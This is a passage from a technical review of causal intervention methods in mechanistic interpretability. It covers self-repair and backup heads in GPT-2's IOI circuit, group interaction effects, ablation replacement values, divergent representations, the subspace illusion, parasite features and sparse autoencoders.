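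Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how self-repair changes with model size. They removed heads that retrieve the right name in the IOI task and split the result into four parts:

harm = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution of the removed heads. R is the relief from heads that normally lower the right name's logit and now lower it less. B is the net response of all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of the final normalization. The comparison covers Pythia models, which all trained on the same data, at a loss of D = 0.5 logits. In the model with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, so the answer became slightly better. In the model with 12 billion parameters, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits stayed lost.

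Part of the reason is that the small model's suppressing heads normally lower the right name's score by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the large model, so the small model can compensate more by reducing that suppression. The large model still compensates. In a second experiment, with a D of 0.85, the harm was 0.58 when the network could respond freely and 0.88 when selected responding heads were held at their clean outputs. Single-head noising may therefore understate a head's importance most in small models, which researchers have also studied most closely. This result is for one task, although the trend also appeared in a second family of models.

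Some compensation happens without any intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The cosine similarity between the outputs of adjacent layers averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The later layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the earlier layer's output, so patching one layer also changes the next layer's correction. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain the backup heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit.

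Models vary widely in how much they can compensate for removed components. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five strongest induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text, from several models. The models lost between 3.6 percent (GPT-2 large) and 63.7 percent of the benefit they gained from repetition. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, and repeated the search on the remaining connections. It found no strong, compact backup, though a more widely distributed one remains possible.

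### Effects of groups

If components can replace one another, a researcher needs to know how the effect of a group relates to the effects of its members. Let Y(C) be the output when the network runs on the clean prompt and every component in the set C takes its corrupted value, and let Y(∅) be the ordinary clean output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that

Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ NIE(M) + Σ xINT(T)

The first sum is over the single components M in C. The second is over every subset T of C with at least two members, and xINT is the cross-interaction of that subset:

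xINT(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) · Y(R), summed over all subsets R of T

For two components, this is

xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(∅) − Y(A, B)

which is the change in A's NIE once B is corrupted. Two components joined by OR have a cross-interaction of 1, because each has no effect until the other is gone. Two joined by AND have a cross-interaction of −1. These signs are the reverse of those of the single-component interaction effect (INT), because xINT measures a change from clean to corrupted and INT the opposite change.

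Measuring pairs of components can miss redundancy among three or more. If any one of three components can produce the output on its own, all three pairs have a cross-interaction of 0, and only the triple has a cross-interaction of 1. A circuit of 26 heads has 67,108,837 subsets with two or more members, so measuring them all is impractical.

It is possible, however, to treat large groups as single components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided the 144 heads of GPT-2 small into the 26 heads of the IOI circuit and the 118 outside it, and noised each group on 1,000 prompt pairs:

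| Heads noised | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the effects of noising the circuit and noising the heads outside it added up, noising all heads would lower the logit difference by 6.19. Noising them all actually lowers it by less than noising the circuit alone does, and the cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52. The outside heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08 once the circuit is noised, which means that they then push the model towards the wrong name.

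A test of faithfulness, the usual measure of a circuit's quality, replaces everything outside the circuit, so here it would record only the loss of 1.44. It would not show what the outside heads do when the circuit is missing.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested whether the backup name movers act as backups for the name movers. If they do, their NIE should grow when the name movers are noised. Four of the eight backups closely resemble name movers, but for three of them (heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) the cross-interaction with the name movers is at most 0.02 logits in size. The negative INT of these three heads must therefore come mostly from interactions with other parts of the network.

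Other heads change much more:

| Head | Group | NIE with name movers intact | NIE with name movers noised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | backup name mover | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.2 | backup name mover | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.25 | 0.27 |

These results are compatible with the original description of the circuit. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct effect on the logits after a knockout, not by their NIE. The eight backups can also compensate as a group even if some members contribute little. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that removing the backups together with the name movers does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

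A positive cross-interaction does not always indicate a backup, though. The S-inhibition heads have positive cross-interactions with both negative name movers, because the negative name movers do less harm without the S-inhibition signal. Noising S-inhibition head 8.6 changes the effect of negative name mover 10.7 from −1.25 to −0.62.

Researchers also use the word "redundancy" for opposite results. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026), removing one of a group of components on a sorting task reduced accuracy by 3.1 percent on average, while removing the whole group reduced it by 43.8 percent. This is the result one would expect if the components can compensate for one another, and the paper describes the circuit as redundant. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studied a model of gene activity and found that the effect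 of removing features together was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, at 0.74 times the sum for pairs and 0.59 times for threes. Interchangeable backups would produce a joint effect larger than the sum. A smaller one is more typical of components that work in series, or of damage that has reached its limit. Reporting the joint effect beside the sum of the single effects avoids this ambiguity.

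### Holding the backups still

In the case of preemption, we can show that Suzy's throw mattered by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Under that condition, the bottle survives if Suzy does not throw. Theories of actual causation, which concern what caused a particular event, call the facts held fixed witnesses. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, apply this idea to activation patching. Their witnesses W are components downstream of the mediators M, and they keep their clean values while M takes its corrupted ones:

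NIE with witnesses = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'), W(a))

Denoising has a counterpart in which the witnesses keep their corrupted values. In both cases, the witnesses cannot respond to the patch.

A researcher seldom knows in advance which components to hold fixed. The relaxed estimand therefore averages over many choices. Let C be the pool of candidate components, p a rule for drawing M and W at random, and S a score such as the NIE with witnesses. The witness-integrated set effect is

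WISE(a, a') = E[S(M, W)], with M and W drawn from p(M, W | C)

Each draw patches the components in M, holds the witnesses in W fixed and lets all other components recompute. Holding the backup fixed as a witness reveals the primary's effect under preemption, but not under overdetermination, because there the backup's clean value is already 1 and keeps the output at 1. Patching both components together reveals a joint effect in both cases, and the method allows this because M can contain several components. However, the result depends on p. Drawing a larger M or more witnesses can give a different value for the same network and prompts, so a study has to report how it drew both sets.

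On the IOI task, ordinary noising gives the name movers an NIE of 0.14 and the backups 0.74, which suggests that the backups contribute most to the answer. With witnesses and sets, the name movers score 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The second ranking matches the roles that Wang and colleagues assigned to these heads. The corrupted prompts here replaced only the second "John" with a third name, so these scores can't be compared with the single-head effects measured on prompts with three unrelated names.

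Drawing enough random sets to score every head would be slow in a large model. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues instead train a method called JuntaLearner to find sets with large effects:

1. Give each candidate head an inclusion score, starting at zero.
2. Add random noise to the scores and select the k heads with the highest totals. Repeat this to get several sets.
3. For each set, choose a fixed share of the downstream heads at random as witnesses. The share can be zero.
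4. Run the network with each set patched and its witnesses held fixed, and measure the effect on a batch of prompt pairs.
5. Use an approximate gradient to raise the inclusion scores of heads that make the effect larger.
6. Reduce k in stages and continue. For GPT-2 small, the default sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.
7. Rank the heads by their gradients over the whole run, after scaling each step and limiting the influence of extreme values.

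The final ranking uses the gradients because the training procedure moves every inclusion score by a similar amount per step. Two heads can therefore end with the same score even if one has a much larger effect.

### How much the new ranking gains

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues tested JuntaLearner on five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using three measures. "Kill" is the share of the behavior lost when the circuit is noised, faithfulness is the share that remains when all other heads are noised, and "net" is the kill score minus the average damage to the model's other tasks. Each score is a weighted average across circuit sizes, with more weight on small circuits.

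| Ranking method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each case | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact single-head NIE, most positive first | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact single-head NIE, largest absolute value first | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner performs almost the same as exact single-head noising. Its larger lead in the first row is partly due to selection, because that row uses the best of 24 to 76 settings, chosen separately for each task, model and measure. The choice between signed and absolute effects in the single-head ranking makes more difference than the choice between the two methods.

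Witnesses contribute little to these scores, and the default settings for all three models use none. From all their training runs, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues estimated that holding every eligible witness fixed lowers all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. These estimates are only about half a standard deviation below zero, which is weak evidence of harm and no evidence of benefit. On Qwen3, witnesses appeared to improve the net score but clearly reduced faithfulness. One possible explanation is that the kill and faithfulness tests let the rest of the network respond normally, while training with witnesses looks for effects that appear when it cannot.

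Starting with large sets of heads and gradually shrinking them improved the estimated scores on all three measures in all three models, compared with training on single heads throughout.

JuntaLearner is also faster than exact noising on large models. Exact noising needs more compute as the number of heads grows, while JuntaLearner's compute depends instead on the number of training steps, sets and prompt pairs. On Llama, which has 1,024 heads, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact noising. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than exact noising.

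### Starting from a known circuit, or from two circuits

A researcher who already knows the primary components can ask a narrower question, which is what becomes important once they are gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removes each remaining head twice, once from the intact network and once from a network without the primary set S, and computes

score of head u = size of u's effect without S − size of u's effect with S

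Effect size here measures how much the model's whole output distribution changes. This corresponds to the last row of the table on redundant causes, so it can detect a backup under both overdetermination and preemption. The paper proves that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same value on any score computed by testing each component only in the intact network. It also proves that the change in a head's effect on the logits equals the sum of its interactions of every order with S. The method measures this sum without calculating the individual terms.

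With the three name movers as S, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup name mover above a randomly chosen other head 94.1 percent of the time. The best score computed from the intact network did so 66.5 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced S with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the 94.1 percent figure fell to about 40 percent, so the method's ranking depends on which heads are removed and not only on how much damage their removal does.

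Results beyond the IOI backups are weaker. In tests on four kinds of mechanism, the score agreed in direction with a separate measure of self-repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The score compares effect sizes, so it could also miss a head such as 11.2, whose effect on the logit difference shrinks as it changes from harming the answer to helping it. Unlike JuntaLearner, the method needs a primary set to start from, so an error in that set affects everything it finds.

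Chen and colleagues' comparison of noising and denoising circuits needs no primary set. Their analysis also explains why ordinary searches leave out redundant components. The smallest circuit with the best faithfulness contains every connection of each AND but only one connection of each OR, since one is enough to preserve the output. They measure completeness by how badly the model performs once the circuit is removed, and the smallest circuit with the best completeness contains every connection of each OR but only one of each AND.

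A search for small, faithful circuits can therefore keep either branch of an OR, and which one may depend on the order of the search or the random seed. This is one reason repeated searches find different circuits. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 seeds, once with noising alone and once with noising and denoising combined. For IOI circuits of 5,000 connections, the combined search reduced the average difference between runs by about 510 connections when it used learned masks, and by about 15 when it used gradient estimates. Removing the circuits found by the combined search also harmed task performance more than removing those found by noising alone.

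Faithfulness did not improve, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the advantage hard to demonstrate. Their analysis predicts this result, since a second branch of an OR adds nothing while the first is working. The combined search also cannot find a fully dormant backup, because patching a component that has the same value on both prompts changes nothing in either direction.

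## When a patch puts the network in a state it would not reach

Researchers intend a patch to change only the mediator's value, and they assume the later layers can process the new value. Overwriting an activation removes the need for positivity, but it can give the later layers an input they never receive in normal use. Their response may then reveal little about how the network usually works.

### Five replacement values

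| Replacement | What the component's value becomes | Which question the result answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | a vector of zeros | What happens without the component's entire output, including any part that is the same on every prompt? |
| Mean | its average over a set of prompts | What happens without the part that varies across those prompts? |
| Noise | its value after random noise enters the computation, often at the token embeddings | How much damage of this size can the behavior survive? |
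| Paired prompt | its value on the corrupted prompt | How much of the change between these two prompts passes through the component? |
| Resampled | its value on a random prompt from a pool | What happens, on average, if the value has nothing to do with the current prompt? |

Zero has no special meaning in a network. If a head adds the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt, replacing its output with zeros may badly damage the network's performance even though the head transmits no information. Replacing the output with its mean changes nothing, because the mean is that same vector.

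*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can harm performance. Deletion removes information about the current prompt. Spoofing inserts false information, so later layers either treat the prompt as a different one or receive a contradictory mixture of information unlike anything in training.

For example, suppose a head writes 1 on half of the prompts and 3 on the rest, and the later layers copy this number to the output. We replace the number and measure the squared error against the original output. The average error is 5 if we replace it with zero, 2 if we use the head's value on a random prompt, and 1 if we use the mean. All three replacements delete the same information, and no replacement that ignores the prompt can have an average error below 1. Spoofing therefore accounts for the error above 1, which is 4 for zero and 1 for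 resampling.

### How far circuit scores depend on the choice

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identifies six choices in testing a circuit: the replacement value, how finely to divide the network, whether to patch components or connections, which token positions to patch, whether to start from the clean or the corrupted prompt, and whether to patch the circuit or everything outside it. Miller and colleagues compared seven influential studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

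A researcher can test whether a circuit is enough to produce a behavior by running the clean prompt and corrupting everything outside the circuit, or by running the corrupted prompt and restoring the circuit's components to their clean values. The two tests are not equivalent, because in the second a restored component also sends its clean value along connections outside the circuit. The researcher may then attribute to the circuit an effect that depends on those connections.

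Miller and colleagues tested published circuits for three tasks, including IOI, and found that small changes in method often altered the faithfulness score substantially. They concluded that the score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit.

Later measurements support this conclusion. Li and Janson ranked the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small by their importance on the IOI task. The ranking from paired prompts correlated at about 0.83 with the rankings from mean and resampled values, but at only 0.59 with the ranking from zeros. Results from paired prompts also depend on the choice of pairs and the direction of the patch. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.15 between the noising and denoising rankings in GPT-2 medium, even lower than in GPT-2 small.

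### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Even if a component naturally produces a value on another prompt, patching that value in can create an unnatural combination with the rest of the network's activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such states divergent representations and give a geometric example. Suppose a network's activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the center, one activation lies at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of the first activation with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the center and therefore outside the disc.

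Grant and colleagues prove that some such patch leaves the natural region unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes, because in any other region the values some coordinate can take depend on the others. The same reasoning applies if one coordinate stands for a head's output and the other for its bypass, since any dependence between the two makes some combinations unnatural.

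Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in three methods. The first adds the difference between two classes' average activations. The second replaces activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate model that describes an activation as a sum of a few features. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains an alignment map from activations to new coordinates so that swapping a chosen coordinate between two prompts changes the output as a simpler algorithm predicts. In all three, the patched activations were further from the natural distribution than natural activations were from one another. They stress that this alone does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

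### When leaving the usual distribution matters

Some departures can't affect the output. If the next operation multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, adding a vector v from the null space of W doesn't change the result, because Wv = 0 and so W(h + v) = Wh. A departure outside the null space can also be harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, replacing a 5 with a 2 in that coordinate doesn't change the output, even if no prompt produces the resulting combination of values.

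Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim being made. Adding v to h leaves the product Wh unchanged but can change the individual terms that sum to it, so a claim about one neuron's contribution may be wrong even though a claim about the whole layer still holds.

Other departures activate parts of the network that are silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small circuit with four inputs and three hidden units:

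- u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The circuit answers A if the sum of the three units is positive, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The patch adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B activation.

| Activation | h | u | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
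| First natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| First natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First B after the patch | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Second B after the patch | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Average of the two As | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

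The patch turns both Bs into As, but the first B becomes an A only because of u₃, which is 0 on every natural input. The result therefore may not show that the added vector represents the class.

The side effect may also appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a third answer, C, and a context value that pushes the output towards C. With the first patched B, the circuit answers A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above, because u₃ also pushes the output towards C. Without the patch, the circuit never answers C at context values below 1. A researcher who tested only low context values would think the patch had no side effects.

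### The subspace illusion

An unnatural state can also make a patch appear to locate a variable in the wrong place. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units:

- d = x, which the output ignores
- s = 0 on every input, although the output would respond to it
- c = x, which carries the signal

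The output is 2s + c. Makelov and colleagues call d causally disconnected and s dormant. Suppose the clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is −1. We patch only the two-dimensional part (d, s), so c keeps its clean value of 1.

To patch along a direction v of length 1, we replace the activation's component along v with that of the corrupted activation and leave the rest alone. Let v = (1, 1)/√2, halfway between d and s. The clean activation (1, 0) has a component of 1/√2 along v and the corrupted activation (−1, 0) has −1/√2. The patch therefore adds −√2 × v = (−1, −1) to the clean activation:

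| What we patch | (d, s) afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 |
| d alone | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| s alone | (1, 0) | 1 |
| d and s together | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction v | (0, −1) | −1 |

Patching v changes the output exactly as changing the input would, although neither d nor s helps to compute the output. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from d and transfers it to s, which then affects the output.

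Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small. The layer 8 MLP in the IOI circuit lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the name position to avoid, and the name movers. However, Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in the MLP's hidden activations and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between prompts that give the first two names in opposite orders.

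| What they patched | Logit difference lost | Answers that became the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Entire MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, the disconnected part lies in the null space of the matrix that writes the layer's output. That null space has at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, so activations can vary with the prompt along many directions that have no effect. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so the last row instead excludes the part that does not affect the three name movers' queries.

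The contrast is good evidence that the residual-stream direction carries the signal and the MLP direction does not. Makelov and colleagues also found an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so the success of the patch depends little on what the MLP has learned.

They found the same pattern in factual recall. A patch along one direction could make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching the entire MLP had almost no effect. They also showed that such patches are closely related to a popular method that edits facts by changing an MLP's weights. This may explain why these edits can work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

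### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, accept in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such directions are common but regard them as facts about a network's geometry. Their main objection is that removing the disconnected part can also weaken a genuine representation.

They demonstrate this with unit c of the copying network. Raising c by 2 and lowering s by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the direction of c overlaps with the null space. Removing the overlap leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). If the clean input is 1 and the other input is 5, patching c gives an output of 5, but patching along the remainder gives 1.8. The test therefore seems to reject the unit that carries the signal.

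This calculation depends on the length of the remainder. Rescaling the remainder to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, restores the full effect of c and gives an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make c look even worse. But the misleading direction then passes the test too, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden space and both remainders point along it. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40 percent of its effect and c keeps only 20 percent. The copying network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

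The general objection is still sound. There is no reason to expect earlier layers to avoid the null space of later ones, so overlap with it does not prove that a direction is spurious. But the case against the MLP direction also rests on the findings that patching the whole layer does not reproduce the effect and that the effect persists with random weights.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP might instead contain two representations of the signal whose effects normally cancel. They consider this implausible because it would have to hold for nearly every MLP between two communicating components. Even if it were true, the layer as a whole would not transmit the signal.

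Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP patch changed only 4.2 percent of answers, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. They point out that a patch can halve a logit difference without changing behavior, for example by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true, but GPT-2 small usually has a large logit difference on this task, so losing nearly half of it is a substantial effect for one component. Wu and colleagues' own results are consistent with the original ones, with an accuracy of about 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP.

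Their criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. A direction that succeeds on that pair might only produce the other answer in the pair, and it may not work for any other fact. The IOI experiment avoids this problem by testing on new names and sentence templates.

### Parasite features

The subspace illusion requires a dormant direction, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that directions the model ordinarily uses can have a similar effect. A parasite feature combines a direction that distinguishes two kinds of input with a causally unrelated direction that controls an output. For instance, a model may represent whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman, and separately control whether the next verb is "is" or "are". An alignment map can connect the two, so that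 patching in the subject's gender changes the verb's number.

To see how, let h_b be the activation we patch and h_s the one that supplies the new value. If the alignment map is linear and we swap its first coordinate, the result is

h_b + [r · (h_s − h_b)] w

The patch reads from direction r and writes to direction w. In a rotation, r and w are the same. Other invertible linear maps let them differ as long as r · w = 1, so r can track gender while w also moves the activation towards a plural verb.

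Let k be how far the patch moves the activation along the controlling direction for each unit of difference along r. The value of k must be small enough that a patch between two inputs of the same kind leaves the output unchanged, and large enough that a patch between inputs of different kinds changes it. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable k exists if the two kinds are far enough apart along r compared with the variation within each kind. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

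The proof also requires the unpatched network's outputs to match those of the proposed algorithm, because a patch between inputs of the same kind only preserves the existing output. The gender example fails this requirement, since a competent model writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". Checking the unpatched model's outputs would therefore rule out the algorithm, even though patches strongly shift the verb in the direction the algorithm predicts.

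Their second experiment has no such obvious flaw. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99 percent accuracy, and a plausible algorithm has a variable for carrying the one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so patching the carry variable from the second sum into the first should give 81.

Rotations could not align the model with this variable. A rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates could, with high accuracy. But three results suggest that the feature it found is parasitic:

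- In the two learned coordinates, sums with and without a carry differ along one diagonal, while the output changes along the other. For a genuine feature, the verb's agreement with a singular or plural subject, ordinary prompts already lie in the regions that produce their outputs.
- Removing both coordinates lowers the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent.
- The same kind of map can connect the carry to adding or subtracting any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6 percent accuracy.

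The third result is the most convincing, because nobody would propose that the model uses a carry to add 7. The second is weaker, since other components may compensate for the loss. The results show that high accuracy under patching does not establish that a feature is genuine, even with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They do not rule out a carry variable in Llama, because the model might represent one non-linearly.

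### Choosing the least harmful replacement

Researchers can rely less on one arbitrary replacement by sampling several and reporting the average result as an interventional effect. But averaging does not remove spoofing, because many of the sampled replacements may conflict with the rest of the network. Reporting the spread as well as the average would show whether a few replacements cause most of the damage.

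Li and Janson's alternative, optimal ablation, uses the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimizes E[L(output with M = a, original output)]

The expectation is over the prompts of the task, and L measures how much the two outputs differ. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can have a lower average loss, because it is either a constant or a random choice among constants, and an average of the constants' losses cannot be below the smallest one.

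For the median component on the IOI task, the loss under optimal ablation was 11 percent of the loss under zero replacement, 18 percent of the loss under resampling and 33 percent of the loss under mean replacement. By Li and Janson's definition, the rest of the loss under each of those three methods is spoofing. Optimal ablation also agreed best with paired prompts (rank correlation 0.907), and doesn't require anyone to design the pairs.

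The method used to remove information can also change which components look important. Li and Janson removed the subject from factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", and restored groups of five attention layers in GPT-2 XL at the last token. When they removed the subject with noise, the best group recovered 20.2 percent of the lost probability. When they used optimal ablation, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6 percent, but groups centered on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of only 1.7 percent, down from 7.0 percent with noise.

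Researchers have to train a* for each task because no formula gives it, and for circuits they have to retrain it whenever the circuit changes. The constant may also be a value that the component never produces, and training could select it because it activates an unused path. Optimal ablation therefore measures how well the network could do without the component's information, but the network may not reach this performance by its usual mechanism.

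This affects one of Li and Janson's arguments. Under optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit their search found had 29 percent lower loss than Wang and colleagues' circuit of the same size. Under other replacements, the gap was about 85 percent. They infer that spoofing had made Wang and colleagues' circuit look bad when it was good. This is plausible, but trained constants might also narrow the gap by helping worse circuits more than better ones.

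### Staying near natural activations

Grant and colleagues instead try to keep patched activations close to natural ones. While training the alignment map, they penalize each patched activation's distance from the average of natural activations that have the variable values the patch is meant to produce. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without making the patches less accurate.

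In a simulated task with ten classes, they trained the map using only a version of this penalty. Divergence fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99 percent. These maps worked better on classes outside their training data. Across 30 runs, greater divergence during training predicted lower accuracy on those classes.

This is encouraging, but the improvement on new classes has been shown only on simulated data. The penalty also applies to both harmless and harmful departures, and Grant and colleagues note that a smaller departure can still activate an unused path. An average of natural activations also may not be natural. For example, in their ReLU circuit, the average of the two class A activations has a sum of 0, so the circuit classifies it as B.

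### Restricting the claim

A researcher can also keep the patch and make a weaker claim, such as that the patch makes Llama answer two-digit sums as if there were no carry. This can be true even if the patch acts through a feature that Llama does not normally use. Claiming that Llama stores the carry in the patched subspace requires further evidence, such as patches of the entire component or a failed attempt to connect the same input to an absurd output.

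Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence outside the null space and repeating the patch in different contexts. Nobody can test every context, so the claim should specify the prompts, replacement values and output measure used. This makes the claim less general, but an unused path can then invalidate it only if someone applies it outside those conditions.

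## When the right variables are not known

Researchers usually assume that the unit they patch, such as a head or a neuron, is a variable in the network's computation. If it is not, the natural indirect effect (NIE) is still exact, but it may be the effect of only part of a variable or of a mixture of several. This can happen even when the patch keeps the network in ordinary states.

### Why recorded activations do not settle the variables

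Suppose a layer encodes two concepts, sentiment (c₁) and formality (c₂). They vary independently across prompts, each following a standard bell curve, and the layer writes them along directions a and b:

activation = c₁a + c₂b

Now rotate the two concepts by 45 degrees, which gives u = (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and v = (c₂ − c₁)/√2. These are also independent, and each also follows a standard bell curve. The same activation is

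activation = u(a + b)/√2 + v(b − a)/√2

Both descriptions fit every recorded activation perfectly, so no amount of recording can favor one over the other.

Patching results depend on which variables we choose. Suppose the output equals c₁, and sentiment changes from 1 on the clean prompt to −1 on the corrupted one while formality stays at 1. Patching c₁ gives an NIE of 2 and patching c₂ gives 0, so c₁ transmits the whole effect. Patching u and v separately gives 1 each, so they seem to share the effect.

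The example requires variables that follow a bell curve, because rotating other independent variables usually makes them dependent. That would help identify the right variables if activations always depended on concepts linearly. For nonlinear relationships, Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that infinitely many sets of independent variables fit the same data, and Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result in 2019. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues cite both results to conclude that recovering hidden variables from data requires assuming some additional structure.

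### Sparse autoencoders

The most popular additional structure is sparsity, the assumption that only a few concepts are present at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) relies on it to rewrite an activation x as a list f of mostly zero numbers, called latents, and then rebuilds x from them:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)
x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here σ keeps the latents at zero or above. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f), where S penalizes having many active latents and λ sets the penalty's strength. Each column of W₂ is the direction that one latent adds to the activation. To use a latent as a mediator, a researcher changes its value from f to f' and adds (f' − f) times its direction to the activation.

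Reading the result as the effect of a concept requires several assumptions:

- The network represents its concepts as directions that add up.
- The sparsest accurate description uses the same variables as the network.
- The encoder can recognize each concept. According to *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), the standard SAE assumes that a flat boundary separates activations with the concept from those without it, while a variant that keeps only the k largest latents assumes that their angles differ.
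- Nothing important is left in the error x − x̂.

The second assumption can fail even when the SAE works as intended. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each color and one for each shape, and would need two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can learn one latent for each of the nine combinations, so it needs only one. The sparsity penalty favors these nine latents, even though the network represents color and shape separately. A researcher who patched the "blue square" latent would find the effect of blueness on squares only, and would have to patch the other two blue latents as well to find its effect on the other shapes.

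Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete set whose units cannot be divided further. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They counted latents from two SAEs as counterparts if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43 percent) had no counterpart in the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE was noticeably worse at reconstructing activations where that latent was active. Adding all the missing latents to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10 percent. Between SAEs of equal size, 94 percent of latents had a counterpart, so chance differences between training runs explain little of the gap.

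This is good evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. To test whether the latents of large dictionaries can be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of a large SAE. The second SAE had 2,304 latents and represented each direction as a combination of about four of them. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model identified the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

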